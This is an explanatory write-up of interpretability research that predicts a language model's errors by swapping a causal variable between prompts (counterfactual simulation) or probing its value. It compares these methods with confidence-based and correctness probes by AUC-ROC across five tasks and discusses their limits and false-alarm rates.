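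Take the sentence "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". In the assumed algorithm, an inner variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. To find this variable in the network, the researchers search for a set of directions Q in the activations such that swapping the part along Q between prompts changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. The swap is

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_test,

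where r_base and r_test are the activations for the two prompts. If Q picks out the first of two numbers, r_base = (3, 7) and r_test = (5, 1) give r_new = (5, 7). The variable comes from the test prompt and everything else from the base prompt.

Counterfactual simulation uses this swap to score a new prompt. Suppose the new prompt is in another language and the model answers with the first name. The experimenter copies the variable from this prompt into ten familiar ones and counts how many times the model then gives the first name. If it does so in nine, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the answer to the new prompt didn't come from the usual mechanism.

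Value probing takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value, here "first" or "second", and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. The score is 0.98 if the classifier gives 98% to one value, and 0.55 if it is split 55 to 45. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

The researchers compared these scores with the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and with probes trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They evaluated each method by its AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The five tasks were completing sentences with names, judging whether a price lies in a given range (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP).

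The older methods were competitive on familiar prompts. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 on prices, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, and the model's confidence scored 0.810 on exam questions, compared with 0.785 for simulation. The differences between methods were larger after changes that kept the task the same but made the model less accurate.

| Task and change | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe on last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
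|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, other language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices, other currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Facts, other language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Facts, other examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Instruction, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

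Counterfactual simulation was best for eight of the ten changes tested, and value probing was much less reliable. The location of a probe also mattered. With other languages, a probe for correctness scored 0.806 on names when it read the causal variable, but only 0.607 when it read the last token. With rephrased sentences, the last-token probe fell to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Many features predict success on familiar prompts, but those that the model uses for the task are more likely to keep predicting it when the prompts change.

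### What the scores can miss

The method works only when the algorithm is known. For the exam questions, the researchers could specify only the multiple-choice format that all the questions share, and the method predicted correctness slightly better than the model's confidence did. Their search also assumes that the variable lies in a linear subspace, and most of the results come from one 2024 model with 8 billion parameters. The simulation runs the model many times per prompt, and it can predict whether an answer is right only after the model gives it, though still before anyone checks it.

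Huang, Tao and colleagues found that some representations in early layers had strong causal effects on the model's answer but were poor predictors of whether it would answer new prompts correctly. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Predicting errors therefore requires measuring a step that fails when the model gets the answer wrong.

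The simulation also needs a prediction of what the copied variable should do, which the researchers allow to come from either the new prompt or the model's answer to it. For sentences with names, the assumed algorithm can find the right answer from the prompt without any activations, so a score based on the prompt partly relies on already having the solution. A score based on the model's answer avoids this, but it can be perfect even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the model mistakenly stores "second" and answers with the second name. Copying "second" into familiar prompts will then produce the second name every time, as the simulation predicts.

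A low score also doesn't show why the model failed. The variable might be unclear because the model selected another task, because it represented the right one weakly, or because an earlier step failed. Distinguishing these causes would require measuring the task representation separately on the same prompt, which the method doesn't do.

Even a detector with a good score gives many false alarms if errors are rare. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but on the instruction task with longer prompts the model was right 96% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 answers would include 40 errors. A detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of right ones would flag 32 wrong answers and 192 right ones, so only one warning in seven would be correct.
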